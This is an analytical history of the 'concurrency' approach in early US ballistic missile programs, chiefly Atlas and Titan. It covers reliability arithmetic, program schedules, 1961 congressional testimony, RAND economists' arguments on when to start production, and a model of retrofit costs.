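# Concurrency in Cold War Missile Programs: Fielding Weapons Before Testing Was Complete, and What It Cost in Reliability

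## What concurrency means and how a missile's reliability is measured

Concurrency means starting to produce or deploy a weapon before its developers have finished designing and testing it. The United States relied on it for its first long-range ballistic missiles, the Air Force's land-based Atlas, Titan and Minuteman and the Navy's submarine-launched Polaris. All four entered service between 1959 and the mid-1960s. Many of the early missiles and warheads proved unreliable, and the services had to modify them after deployment. Whether concurrency caused these problems has been disputed on and off ever since.

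Major General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile program, coined the term "concurrency" in early 1958, according to *History of Concurrency* (Foote, 1986), an Air Force thesis.

### The usual order, and what overlap changes

A weapon program has five main stages: design, developmental test, operational test, production and deployment. In a developmental test, engineers check under controlled conditions whether a design works as specified. In an operational test, ordinary military crews use production weapons in conditions as close to service as possible. Glass (1988) notes in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, that a weapon is supposed to succeed in operational testing before it is approved for production.

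Before the Second World War the American services mostly kept to that order. They built perhaps a single prototype, tested it exhaustively, and placed a production order if everything worked. Only then did the manufacturer make its tools and the service prepare bases and crews. Here is how an invented missile program might run on each plan:

| Stage | One after another | Overlapped |
|---|---|---|
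| Design | years 1–2 | years 1–2 |
| Developmental test | years 3–4 | years 2–4 |
| Operational test | year 5 | year 5 |
| Production | years 6–9 | years 3–6 |
| Deployment | from year 7 | from year 4 |

With overlap, the missile reaches its initial operational capability, the date when the service declares it can use the first units, three years sooner. Suppose the operational test in year 5 exposes a bad valve. On the sequential plan engineers correct a drawing, but on the overlapped plan the factory has already been building missiles for two years. At 50 missiles a year, about 100 contain the valve, and some of those are on alert. Each needs a retrofit, a change made to a weapon already built. Germany's V-2 rocket of the Second World War is an extreme case. Foote cites a count of more than 65,000 engineering orders to make it work after it had gone into production.

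Glass turned the overlap into a number. If initial operational testing runs from date *t*₁ to date *t*₂, and the Pentagon approves production on date *P*, then

concurrency = (*t*₂ − *P*) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × 100.

On Glass's scale, a program scores 0 if all its testing comes before production is approved and 100 if all of it comes after. A program that tests from January to December and approves production at the end of April scores 67, with eight of the twelve months of testing still to come. The scale is crude at the top end, because a program that approves production the day before operational testing begins scores 100, the same as one that approves it two years before, as in the right-hand column.

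The missile builders overlapped more than testing and production. As early as October 1954, planners had a single calendar of decision dates for components, test installations and training, according to a 1964 history in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Bases were under construction while the missile was still in flight test. This overlap was difficult to manage because the parts of the program depended on one another. If a fuel pump vibrated more than its specification allowed, engineers might have to change the engine, the structure and even the warhead, according to a 1960s retrospective in the same magazine.

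### Three things that concurrency is not

People often use "concurrency" to mean a crash program, one with top priority and orders to put speed ahead of cost. Foote lists what such a program needs: a serious threat, great freedom for its managers, unrestricted resources, and close cooperation with motivated contractors. In 1917 the US Navy asked the engineer Elmer Sperry Jr. for depth charges, which nobody in the meeting could describe, and had more than 500 within four months. Foote regards concurrency as a new name for the way such programs had always worked. The missile program was both concurrent and a crash program, but other programs have been concurrent without being crash programs. Glass classed 13 of 31 major weapon programs as highly concurrent in 1988, and they can hardly all have had top priority.

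Developing two designs in parallel is also different from concurrency, because a backup protects a program against the failure of one technical approach without putting anything untested into the field. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting* records that the Air Force ordered backups for every Atlas component, and that early in 1955 these grew into a second missile, Titan.

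Limited early production, now called "low-rate initial production", overlaps with testing but caps output. In the mid-1950s, after B-47 bombers had gone straight from the production line to a modification line, the Air Force tried holding output down for 18 to 24 months while testing finished. The cap helps only if it stays low. In *Weapon Systems*, testimony to the Senate from Congress's audit office, Conahan (1990) reported that the Pentagon's inspector general considered the "low-rate" phase of the C-17A transport aircraft tantamount to a decision for full production. Glass observes that few programs are canceled after reaching low-rate production, even though the formal commitment to full production comes later.

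### Why Washington was in a hurry

In February 1954 a panel of scientists under the mathematician John von Neumann, known as the Teapot Committee, advised the Air Force that it could deploy an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) by 1960. Hydrogen bombs had made the idea practical because they were so light and powerful that a missile could miss by miles and still destroy its target. In September 1955 the National Security Council (NSC) warned of the gravest consequences if the Soviet Union got a working ICBM well ahead of the United States, and it gave the American research and development program priority over all others; the text appears in *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) and Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile (IRBM) Programs* (1960). In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. By January 1958 the top priority extended to "achieving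 operational capability" as well as research, and it covered Atlas, Titan, Polaris and the medium-range Thor and Jupiter, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at 352nd NSC Meeting*. Bair (2003), in *An Examination of Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Development Within the United States*, argues that engineers were already working as fast as they could and that Sputnik mainly raised the number of missiles, from a planned force of 20 or 30 to about 1,000. The number matters for reliability because every extra copy of a faulty design is another missile to repair.

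### Reliability as a product

Reliability is the probability that a weapon works when ordered to. For a missile, it is the product of the probabilities that it launches, flies correctly and detonates, because a failure at any step means the weapon fails.

Take an invented missile. It launches 85% of the time, 75% of those launched fly correctly, and 95% of the warheads that arrive detonate. Then

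0.85 × 0.75 × 0.95 ≈ 0.61.

Out of 100 missiles ordered to fire, 85 leave the ground, about 64 reach the target and about 61 explode there. Nearly four in ten fail, even though no single stage looks disastrous. Improving the weakest stage, flight, would help most. Raising flight reliability to 0.90 would lift overall reliability from about 0.61 to 0.73, while a perfect warhead would lift it only to 0.64.

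The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Statistical Methods of Reliability Determination* (1969) splits the product more finely, into pre-launch checkout, launch, flight, impact and warhead. It gives two conditions for multiplying the reliabilities of separate parts: the failure of any part must mean the failure of the whole, and the parts must fail independently, without one breaking another or the same stress affecting both. If cold weather weakens the battery and stiffens the hydraulics, the failures will cluster in the same missiles and the product will be wrong. Independence matters in practice because crews normally fire test missiles without a live nuclear warhead, so the warhead's figure has to come from other tests.

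The reliability figure does not account for enemy action or for whether the crew receives a valid order and carries it out. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, quotes the definition that US Strategic Command, which plans nuclear operations, adopted in a 2020 instruction: the probability that a warhead detonates at its designated target, "excluding the effects of enemy action". Hayes gives a hypothetical case in which a weapon is 90% reliable and its crew has an 85% chance of receiving and acting on the order, so the real chance of use is 0.90 × 0.85, or about 77%.

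Military planners cared about reliability because it determined how many missiles they needed. If each missile works with probability *r*, the chance that at least one of *n* missiles works is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) operated the bombers and land-based missiles. *What Reliability Means to SAC* (Anderson, 1960), a paper from its headquarters, gives an example with 200 targets and a required 95% chance of destroying each. At 80% reliability, this takes two missiles per target, or 400 in all. At 40%, it takes six per target, or 1,200.

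That arithmetic assumes that missiles fail independently, an assumption that matters a great deal for weapons built in a hurry. It does not hold when every missile has the same fault. If all six missiles contain the same defective part, and the part always fails, firing six is no better than firing one.

### Why a few launches leave so much doubt

Reliability cannot be observed directly, so testers estimate it by firing some missiles and dividing the number of successes by the number fired. If 5 of 10 succeed, the estimate is 50%, but missiles with a true reliability of 40% or 65% could easily produce the same result.

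A 95% confidence interval puts limits on this doubt. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of a handbook from the US standards agency, sets out the exact method for finding the lowest and highest reliabilities reasonably consistent with the observed score. For five successes in 10 firings, the interval runs from 19% to 81%. If the true reliability were 19%, five or more successes would occur only about one time in 40, and if it were 81%, five or fewer would be equally rare. The "95%" describes the method, meaning that someone who used it on many series of tests would get an interval containing the true reliability in at least 95% of them.

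Anderson calculated that 10 successes in 20 firings narrow the range for a missile's true reliability to between 27% and 73%. By the same method, it takes about 100 firings to narrow it to 40%–60%, and each firing uses up a missile. A cautious planner therefore works from the bottom of the range. In another of Anderson's examples, 20 firings give a success ratio of 0.40, but the planner can be 90% confident only that the true figure is at least 0.25. That raises the requirement from six missiles per target to about ten, with the extra four needed only because there were so few tests.

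Even these intervals are optimistic, because they assume that every firing tests the same missile under the conditions of real use. Anderson complained that a system developed in Florida and demonstrated in California was not a true measure of a missile based in Wyoming. Concurrency adds to the problem because engineers can change the design between firings. If they change it after the fifth, the first five tested a missile that the service no longer plans to rely on. Testers can pool all the results and get a narrower interval for a mixture of designs, or discard the early results and start again with a wide interval.

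### Did the overlap cause the faults?

Judging how concurrency affected the early missiles' reliability requires separating the faults it caused from those that new technology would have caused on any schedule.

Overlap can spread a fault that it did not cause. A badly designed valve would be flawed under either plan in the table above, but with overlap, more missiles contain it by the time a test exposes it, and the country relies on those missiles for longer. Overlap may also create faults, for instance when a late change to one part means it no longer fits another part already in production. Some defects, such as slow corrosion, might escape even a long test program, in which case delaying deployment would not have helped much.

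A second Atlas program, run in the old order, would settle the matter, but there was none. Glass makes the same complaint about later weapons, noting that the Pentagon did not give Congress a non-concurrent plan alongside the concurrent one, so analysts had no benchmark. The closest substitute is Foote's comparison with Snark and Navaho, two long-range cruise missiles that the Air Force developed in the same years, for similar purposes, through its ordinary channels. Both did worse than the ballistic missiles. Snark ran six years late, and the Air Force cancelled Navaho. This counts against the idea that the conventional route would have been safe, but it's a poor test of concurrency because the programs differed in other ways. The ballistic missiles also had top priority, backup designs and managers with unusual freedom, and the cruise missile programs compressed their own schedules once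 they had fallen behind.

Foote's wartime evidence is more useful, I think it is fair to say, than the comparison of missiles.

Aircraft have at least a partial control group. Four of the 19 major American models of the Second World War were already in production by June 1940, before the rush began, and they also needed significant changes throughout the war. Foote concludes that overlap was a main contributor to the retrofits, but not the only one.

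Judgments of the missile programs also depend on how success is measured. The retrospective in Air & Space Forces Magazine says concurrency worked, but it bases this on speed: the first Atlas squadron was ready in little more than five years, when von Neumann's committee had expected six to eight. The same article reports that more than 60% of test firings succeeded for every type of ICBM, then concedes that the reliability of the force in war was "another matter completely".

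Several kinds of evidence bear on whether concurrency made missiles less reliable. Program records can show how many missiles left the factory before a given test, but dates alone don't establish a cause. Economists can work out in theory when early production is worthwhile, by weighing the harm from delay against the expense of repairs. Launch records and operational tests give failure rates, but with wide margins of error. Accident investigations and warhead inspections come closest to establishing causes, because an investigator can trace a failure to one part or procedure and ask whether more testing would have caught it. However, they cover only one failure at a time.

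Policy changes allow before-and-after comparisons. In 1969, for example, the Pentagon adopted "fly before you buy", the rule that a weapon must pass realistic tests before full production, although much else changed in those years too. Audits, including those of the F-35 fighter, can show how much retrofits cost. Statistics across many programs can show whether overlap and rising costs go together, but not which caused the other. Software updates and military AI are newer cases where a repair may take days instead of years. Test results and field reports can show whether a quick repair removes the old problem or introduces new faults.

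## Program records: building Atlas and Titan while they were still being tested

The Air Force originally planned to develop Atlas slowly. In the early 1950s the Air Staff, the service's headquarters, wanted engineers to develop the engines, fuselage, guidance and reentry vehicle before building a test missile, according to the Warren Museum's *Atlas (SM-65)*. In December 1952 a committee of scientific advisers recommended a phased program that would not have produced a working missile until 1965, as Neufeld recounts in *Bernard A. Schriever* (2005), an official biography.

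The first Atlas missiles went on alert in 1959. Concurrency saved some development time, but so did looser requirements for the missile. According to Neufeld (1990), a longer official history, the Air Force wanted an 8,000-pound warhead and half of all shots within 1,500 feet of the target when it revived the project in 1951. By 1954 its advisers would accept a 1,500-pound warhead and a miss of three miles.

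### How Schriever organized the work

In August 1954, Schriever took command of the Western Development Division, a new office in a former parochial school near Los Angeles. He had insisted on sweeping authority as a condition of taking the job. He compared the task to asking General Motors to build the roads, bridges and service stations as well as the cars, and to teach everyone to drive, all at once.

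The Air Force normally hired one prime contractor to develop a whole weapon. Schriever instead gave each major subsystem to a separate company. For Atlas, Convair built the airframe and assembled the missile, North American made the engines, General Electric the nose cone and Sperry Rand the radio guidance. Ramo-Wooldridge, a young engineering firm, was responsible for making sure the parts would work together, and the Air Force barred it from making missile hardware. The companies could work at the same time, but each had to design to specifications for neighboring parts that had not yet flown.

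The test program assumed that production would start early. Bair describes a rule against "dead-end testing", under which engineers tested a component only in the form it would have in the production missile, and only if it came from a production line that used full-production procedures. To save time, the Air Force also dropped a plan for special test vehicles and instead flew increasingly complete versions of Atlas itself. The A model had little more than an airframe, booster engines and an autopilot. Later models added another engine, full guidance and a nose cone that separated. This was a sensible way to find faults early, but it committed the factory to a design before the first flight.

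The Air Force developed Titan as a backup in case Atlas failed. Convair had made the Atlas airframe from stainless steel so thin that it needed gas pressure to hold its shape, and skeptics feared that it would crumple when the engines fired, according to the National Park Service's *First Generation ICBMs*. In October 1955 the Air Force therefore hired the Martin Company to build Titan with a conventional airframe, and it chose different companies for the other subsystems. The fear about Atlas turned out to be unfounded.

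Titan was insurance against Atlas failing, but the two programs were less separate than they looked. Schriever's office told both teams to keep their subsystems as interchangeable as possible. When Air Force Secretary Donald Quarles was cutting costs in 1956 and the Air Staff favored dropping Titan, Schriever replied that this could delay Atlas, because the two programs depended on each other's subsystem tests. He saved Titan, but to get the budget through he canceled one of its engine projects and cut back its nose-cone tests, which are the kind of work that exposes faults.

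Schriever also needed quick decisions. A member of his staff charted the usual chain of Pentagon approvals, and people compared the result to a bowl of spaghetti. In November 1955, new rules called the Gillette Procedures replaced most of that chain with two committees, one under the Secretary of the Air Force and one in the office of the Secretary of Defense. The number of reviewing authorities fell from 42 to 10. According to Butz's admiring 1964 magazine article, *The USAF Missile Program, A Triumph of Orderly Engineering*, Schriever could take a serious problem straight to the Secretary of the Air Force and, if necessary, to the President. The change reduced delay, but it also left fewer people outside the program with a formal chance to ask whether the missile was ready.

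As Schriever explained in *The Air Force's Ballistic Missile Program* (1958), his management team brought together the development office, a contracting office, Ramo-Wooldridge and the Strategic Air Command, which would operate the missiles, "to compress time". His planners started from an operational date of 1960 and worked backwards. Bair reports that they estimated 40 months to build the operational bases and 33 months to develop the training and teach the crews and mechanics. For a missile due in January 1960, base work had to start in September 1956 and training in April 1957, both before Atlas first flew in June 1957.

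The same estimates give a rough idea of how much time the Air Force saved by building bases during flight testing. If it had started the first base only after Atlas made a fully successful flight in December 1957, and the base had taken 40 months, it would have been ready in April 1961. Waiting until the D model, the first version meant for service, succeeded in July 1959 would have delayed the base to November 1962. Work at the first site actually took at most 28 months, which would move those dates to April 1960 and November 1961. The first base was ready in September 1959, so the overlap saved between seven months and a little over three years.

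### The Atlas calendar

Most of the flight dates below come from Cleary's *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 5*, a history of the Air Force's missile-testing unit at Cape Canaveral. Most of the others come from Neufeld's two histories and Bair.

| Date | Flight tests | Factory, bases and crews |
|---|---|---|
| August 1956 | none yet | Convair delivers the first missile |
| Autumn 1956 | none yet | Staff begin writing courses for launch crews |
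| May 1957 | none yet | Work starts on launch sites at the future Vandenberg base, California |
| June 1957 | First flight; the engines lose thrust after 24 seconds | |
| August 1957 | | Air Force picks Warren, Wyoming, as the first full operational base |
| September 1957 | Second flight fails | |
| October 1957 | | Planned start of crew training |
| December 1957 | First complete success | |
| November 1958 | First flight over the full 5,500 nautical miles | |
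| April–June 1959 | First three D missiles all explode within three minutes | First Vandenberg complex already built or nearly so; work under way for squadrons at Warren and Offutt, Nebraska |
| July–August 1959 | Two D missiles succeed | |
| September 1959 | D tests continue | Air Force accepts Atlas on the 1st; a service crew makes its first launch days later |
| October 1959 | D tests continue | Three missiles with nuclear warheads go on alert on the 31st |

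The alert date is from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas* (2009).

When the Air Force accepted Atlas, its test unit at the Cape had flown the D model five times, and three of those missiles had exploded. Two successes in five firings are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true reliability anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The Air Force also had evidence from some 20 flights of the A, B and C models and from a great many ground tests of parts, but the D was the model going on alert. Eight more D missiles flew from the Cape after the decision, in the last four months of 1959. Cleary counts five of them as very successful and three as meeting some of their objectives, which is decent support for the design.

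Only two of the eight missiles launched in the first half of 1959 were highly successful, and the failures delayed the program by 60 days. Construction of launch sites for the next squadrons continued, whereas a sequential plan would have halted all later work until engineers understood the failures.

The pressure eased once, in July 1956, when Quarles changed the goal from the earliest *possible* deployment to the earliest *practicable* one and stretched out the program to save money. The policy lasted until Sputnik, 15 months later. Neufeld's biography of Schriever finds no perceptible harm from the slowdown and suggests that it may even have helped, because planners spent longer on the launch facilities. Bair thinks that the budget cuts of those years lost precious time. Neither measures how the slower pace affected reliability, although this period is the nearest thing in the Atlas record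 to an experiment with less overlap.

### Three models in about three years

Atlas did not go into the field as one missile. By December 1959 the Air Force planned 13 squadrons, divided among three models:

| Model | Guidance | Launch site | Blast pressure it could survive | Squadrons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Mainly radio commands from the ground | Above ground | about 5 pounds per square inch | 4 |
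| E | Inertial, entirely on board | Lying in a roofed "coffin" | 25 | 3 |
| F | Inertial, entirely on board | Upright in an underground silo | 100 | 6 |

The D model kept radio guidance to hasten the first deployment, according to the 1964 history in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Its designers had always wanted inertial guidance, in which instruments on the missile track its motion without outside help, but that required a massive research program first. With the radio system, a ground station could guide only one missile every 15 minutes, and the launchers had to stand close around it, so one enemy warhead or bad accident might destroy the whole group. General Thomas White, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, had accepted in advance that the first missiles would have "certain marginal technical features". These weaknesses were deliberate and should be counted separately from the faults that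 nobody expected.

Each new model removed some of the weaknesses but made the force harder to maintain. A D squadron needed spare parts, test equipment and trained mechanics for a radio station that an E squadron did not have. The E and F missiles had similar guidance but very different launch equipment, so a repair manual for the E's coffin was of little use in the F's silo. A fault in a part all three models shared, such as an engine valve, could require three sets of instructions for reaching it and three rounds of checks afterwards. The squadron at Vandenberg eventually had D, E and F missiles at the same time, nine in all.

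When engineers changed the missile, the Army's construction branch often had to tear out finished work and begin again. Bair reports that by April 1962 the branch had issued 2,676 contract modifications and change orders for the Atlas launch sites, which added $96 million, or 40%, to the original price. Some cost increases had other causes. The estimate for Atlas ground equipment in fiscal year 1961 rose from $367.2 million to $606.6 million, but $113.4 million of that increase came mostly from a decision to give six squadrons more launchers.

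Testing and construction apparently overlapped almost as much for the second and third Atlas models, the E and F, even though Atlas had already flown. Contractors started on the E bases at Fairchild, Washington, and Forbes, Kansas, before the end of 1959, and the first Atlas flight with inertial guidance came in 1960. At Vandenberg the Air Force was building one test site for each model, where engineers could put the missile together with its service equipment. The E site was due in May 1961, about three months before the first E squadron was to be handed over. The F site was due in October 1961, and contractors were supposed to finish construction for every F squadron by December. Any silo flaw that showed up at the test site would have been built into the silos at six other bases.

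The Air Force finished activating the Atlas squadrons at the end of 1962. It retired all three models between May 1964 and March 1965, although it had planned to keep the D until 1967. The last squadrons activated served for just over two years, so any retrofit had little time to justify its cost.

Titan followed a similar schedule, somewhat later. The Air Force chose its first base, Lowry in Colorado, in August 1957, and the missile first flew in February 1959. As of May 1961, the first squadron was due that August, production was reaching its peak of eight missiles a month, and the year's plan still included 18 development launches. By then Martin was well into its work on the successor, Titan II, whose propellants could be stored in its tanks.

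The Titan managers wanted to fire the missile from inside its silo, but they would not commit the first squadrons to this before tests showed that the missile could survive the noise and heat. Titan I therefore rode to the surface on an elevator before launch. Engineers tried scale models, then a missile held down in a silo, and on 3 May 1961 they fired one out of a silo at Vandenberg without trouble. The program director, Colonel John McCoy, said that the result validated his team's concurrent work on Titan II, which had relied on silo launch before the test proved it possible.

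### What the generals told Congress

McCoy was speaking to a House subcommittee on 16 May 1961, at a budget hearing published as *Missile Procurement, Air Force* (1961). The main witness was Major General Thomas Gerrity, who now ran the ballistic missile program. He expected to hand over launchers at about one a week toward the end of 1961, one a day toward the end of 1962, and two a day in 1963, when Minuteman would make up most of the deliveries. Atlas production was to reach 14 missiles a month by late 1961. By the middle of 1964 the force would have 132 Atlas, 114 Titan and 600 Minuteman missiles. (Some of these figures survive in a copy on which somebody has written by hand, apparently filling in what censors cut from the public version.)

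At that pace, more launchers are built with a fault before anyone traces it. If tracing takes 30 days, about four more launchers will have the fault at a rate of one a week, compared with 60 at two a day.

Gerrity's charts showed that of 231 test launches, including Thor and the rockets that carried satellites, 159 had succeeded completely, 34 had succeeded partly, and 38 had failed. The success rate was 69%, or 84% counting partial successes. Representative Gerald Ford said the Air Force used to forecast about 50% and asked whether Lieutenant General Mark Bradley, the deputy chief of staff for materiel, would now raise the figure. Bradley declined, saying that the test launches had been made under careful circumstances and that 50% was still about right for the missiles on the pads. Earlier that morning he had told the committee that the missiles were "not nearly as reliable as they must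 be", though he was sure they would improve.

Asked why missiles in service would do worse than missiles in testing, Bradley said the missile had to work together with the pad, test equipment, production equipment and Strategic Air Command crews. The test firings, by contrast, had been carried out by people who "grew up with it". He also noted that hardly any two configurations were exactly the same. Operational testing examines these things, but the Air Force had put the missiles on alert before doing much of it.

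The 50% applied only to missiles that were ready to fire. Gerrity said 22 of the 27 operational Atlas missiles were ready that day. If half of those worked, the country could count on about 11.

Bradley's figure of about 50% is better read as an expert's judgment than as a measurement. He cited no number of firings, and was repeating a forecast that another general had made several years before and that he agreed still seemed right. He may also have had reasons to give a low figure. The subcommittee's chairman, George Mahon, observed that doubts about missiles were connected to the argument for keeping bombers, and Bradley was responsible for buying both. But Gerrity, who had good reason to defend the missiles, also accepted about 50%.

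To reach the reliability target of 90%, Gerrity's engineers gave every part its own requirement, down to 0.9987 for a type of capacitor. Even at that level, the chance that a hundred parts all work is only 88%. The program went ahead before reaching the target. Asked what standard a missile had to meet at each stage, Gerrity said that the objective was not firm, and that with reliability at "roughly 70 percent or above" the program proceeded while engineers worked on the details.

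Ford then concluded that the first squadron would be the least reliable and the thirteenth the most, and that the Air Force would have to request more money to bring the first six or seven up to standard. Colonel John Zoeckler, the Atlas project officer, agreed that it would if it decided it needed the extra reliability. He thought Atlas was unlikely to reach 90% reliability without spending past the point of diminishing returns. The contract for the F model specified 85%.

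McCoy expected Titan I's in-flight reliability to start at about 50% and reach about 70% by the sixth squadron. If failures were independent, a planner who wanted a 95% chance of at least one success would have to assign five missiles from the first squadron or three from the sixth. The Air Force had not yet decided whether to go back and modify the first squadron's missiles.

Zoeckler and McCoy described later missiles as better than earlier ones, which would be true on any schedule. But Colonel Samuel Phillips, who ran the Minuteman program, cited the schedule itself. He expected full reliability only from about the second wing, and said "time is the reason" it would not come sooner. The development program was very short, and making the electronics dependable took a great deal of work.

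Most of what survives on Atlas and Titan comes from people who ran the programs, or from official historians working largely with their papers. They recorded dates carefully because their superiors judged them on dates, but they recorded faults less precisely. For example, Butz reports that five Atlas missiles in a row exploded in 1959, while Neufeld, in a longer history, reports three failures in a row, counting only the D model. Both may be right, but neither explains what broke in each missile.

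The hearing has the same gap. Gerrity told the committee that his investigators had traced every failure and that no cause they found had made a later test fail. When asked about the timing of the satellite launch failures, he later submitted figures showing eight failures in 61 launches, with one in the first third of the program, three in the second and four in the last. Eight failures are too few to show a trend, and the rockets had changed during the program. But he did not list the causes, so the committee could not check whether any of the later failures had the same cause as an earlier one.

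## Economic theory: when starting production early pays

While Schriever's contractors were building Atlas, economists at RAND, an Air Force-funded research institute, were studying how the services developed weapons. Several concluded that production usually started too soon. *Schriever, the Atlas ICBM, and the question of concurrency*, a post on the procurement blog Acquisition Talk, names Armen Alchian, Kenneth Arrow, Jack Hirshleifer and Burton Klein among those who wanted thorough testing first.

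They disagreed with Schriever only about when to commit to production. Both sides wanted to start testing hardware early, and both were willing to pay for backup designs.

### What overlap is supposed to buy

The main benefit is earlier deployment, but there are two other arguments for overlap.

One reason to start production early is that the factory needs testing too. A design that works well in ten handmade copies may be almost impossible to make by the hundred, and nobody finds out until production starts. Acquisition Talk grants this point and notes that Elon Musk argued the same about the Starlink satellites. RAND's case studies suggest that production problems are usually modest. *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein 1962) found that they ordinarily took comparatively little effort to overcome, with exceptions such as the B-58 bomber, which needed a new process for making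 honeycombed aluminum. A short pilot run would also expose many of these problems without full-rate production.

The other argument for starting production early is that it keeps a contractor's workforce together. A contractor that finishes a design and then waits a year for test results has to pay idle staff or lose them. Acquisition Talk's *David Packard on the benefits of prototyping* (2020) quotes Packard, then deputy secretary of defense, telling a House subcommittee in 1971 that teams produce much more when they work continuously than in "stop and go fashion". But a steady run of prototypes also keeps engineers busy. *Processes of Weapon Systems Innovation* (Lofgren, 2018) recounts testimony that the French aircraft company Dassault averaged one prototype a year for nearly 20 years, with the government paying for development separately from production. Prototyping doesn't provide work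 for machinists on a production line, so the argument still has some force for them.

This leaves time as the benefit that has to justify most of the cost.

### The RAND case for cheap tests first

Arrow (1955), in *Economic Aspects of Military Research and Development*, treated development as an economic service, like those sold on private markets. Klein thought this service consisted mainly of learning. An engineer designing a bridge mostly applies what is already known, whereas someone developing a fighter plane has to find out what is possible, how much it will cost and whether it will be useful.

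Klein drew on about fifty case studies. Of six fighters he described, four ended up with different engines from those planned, three with different electronics, and five with extensively modified airframes. Only one kept both its planned technology and its planned role. When an aircraft changes this much, tools and spare parts made for the original version may be worth very little.

A developer should therefore avoid settling on one design while information is still cheap. *Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions* describes choosing a course that is consistent with many possible end products, then narrowing the choice as development proceeds. Klein wrote that testing a preliminary model of a jet engine might cost $5 million to $15 million, while serious problems could still appear after a developer had spent $150 million.

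In a simplified example, full development of an engine costs $100 million. The first $15 million pays for a test that shows whether the design is good. Each design has an even chance of being good.

- **Commit to one design at the start.** The developer spends $100 million for a 50% chance of a good engine, or $200 million per good engine on average.
- **Test three designs, then finish one that works.** The tests cost $45 million. The chance that at least one design is good is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, and finishing it costs another $85 million. The average spending is 45 + 0.875 × 85 ≈ $119 million, or about $136 million per good engine.

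The advantage disappears if the first test is expensive or gives the developer little information. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, modeled this choice mathematically and found the case for parallel designs clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Atlas met the first two conditions. The third varied by component. Klein noted that preliminary tests were relatively much cheaper for missile guidance than for large solid-fuel engines.

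Cheap tests are much less informative about reliability, as Frederic Scherer, an economist on a Harvard project about weapons buying, pointed out in a comment printed with Klein's paper. Doubts about a design's feasibility and performance fall sharply early in development, but doubts about reliability usually remain until late. Klein also called reliability problems among the most unpredictable things about new equipment. In ten of the twelve airborne radar programs that RAND examined, development costs after the first full-scale test were several times the costs before it, even though the basic principles were well known.

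So early prototypes help a program avoid picking the wrong design, but they do little to stop it from picking a good design that keeps breaking down. *System Acquisition Strategies* (Perry, Smith and colleagues, 1971), a later RAND study, even recommended putting off the demonstration of reliability until prototypes had shown adequate performance. For reliability, the RAND case therefore depends on its other half, which is to delay production during the long and expensive tests that follow. Concurrency was meant to avoid this delay.

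Schriever's program followed some of this advice, in that it had backups and flew incomplete missiles. But its rule against "dead-end testing" excluded rough early models, whereas Klein admired developers who tested even rudimentary hardware. Klein saw much to gain from rushing missiles into test, but called this "an entirely different matter from rushing them into production".

### Time against cost

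Scherer defended haste in some cases. He was finishing *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (1962) with the economist Merton Peck, which treats a weapon program as a set of trade-offs among time, cost and quality. On this view, a service should pay extra for earlier deployment whenever it values the months gained more than the money. Scherer thought urgent programs typically gave up "just a few percentage points" of performance, such as speed or range. He cited a common saying that the last 10% of performance or reliability takes half the effort.

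Klein asked whether the measures Scherer had in mind included "does the thing work?" Of the six fighters, the one the Air Force pushed hardest needed the most extensive modifications before entering service.

In his reply, Scherer conceded part of the argument. If a service rushes an ambitious system into production in the middle of development, he wrote, "it probably will not work, at least not very well". He advised anyone who needs a weapon quickly to use proven components or spend heavily on backups. This advice is the most useful result of the exchange because it helps identify when overlap is reasonable. Atlas fits it only partly. The program had backups and relaxed requirements, but much of the missile was still new.

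Peck and Scherer also found that the programs that ran latest tended to exceed their budgets most. Williamson (2014), in *A Systems Estimation Approach to Cost, Schedule, and Quantity Outcomes*, gives the correlation as 0.57 and notes that a later RAND study found none. A positive correlation is compatible with the idea that speed costs money. It is measured across different programs, and a difficult program is likely to be both late and expensive, whereas the trade-off between speed and cost is between a fast plan and a slow plan for the same weapon.

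### A retrofit model

Suppose a factory builds *r* missiles a month while testing continues, and it takes *m* months to find a fault and stop building it into new missiles. Then *r* × *m* missiles need the fix. If each fix costs *c*, retrofitting them costs *r* × *m* × *c*.

At the planned Atlas peak of 14 missiles a month, a fault found after six months would already be in 84 missiles (14 × 6). The number of faulty missiles stops growing when production ends. A fault that stayed hidden for ten months at the peak rate would be in 140 missiles, more than the entire planned force of 132.

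Now let *F* be the number of such faults, *G* the number of months by which overlap brings deployment forward, and *V* the value of having the force one month sooner. Overlap pays if

*G* × *V* > *F* × *r* × *m* × *c*.

*F* should include only faults that a longer test program would have caught before production.

The first row of the table below is a hypothetical example that takes only its production rate from Atlas. It assumes 20 faults, six months to find each, $100,000 per fix and a gain of 12 months. Each of the other rows changes one thing from the first.

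| Case | Missiles with each fault | Retrofit bill | Value of a month needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 84 | $168 million | $14 million |
| Immature technology: 40 faults | 84 | $336 million | $28 million |
| Slow discovery: nine months | 126 | $252 million | $21 million |
| Costly access: $250,000 per fix | 84 | $420 million | $35 million |
| Fixes grouped into four visits | 84 | $87 million | $7 million |
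| Production held to four a month | 24 | $48 million | $4 million |

The grouped case assumes that $60,000 of each $100,000 is spent on reaching the part, for example by opening the silo and taking the missile off alert. Making five fixes per visit means paying for access four times instead of 20, but it also leaves known faults in place until the next visit. Holding down production looks cheap in the table, but it also means that fewer missiles arrive early, so each month gained is worth less.

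Finding a fault can be slow even after it causes a failure. Klein found that experts reviewing a test program often could not agree on what caused a major malfunction, and the factory cannot correct a fault until someone identifies it.

The C-5A transport aircraft is an extreme case of costly access. Perry (1979), in *American Styles of Military R&D*, recounts that its builder removed about 14,000 pounds of structure, mostly from the wing, to meet the contract's specifications. The Air Force later decided that this had weakened the aircraft too much and planned to replace the wing on every C-5A, at a likely cost of more than $1.3 billion. Perry partly blames an early commitment to high-rate production.

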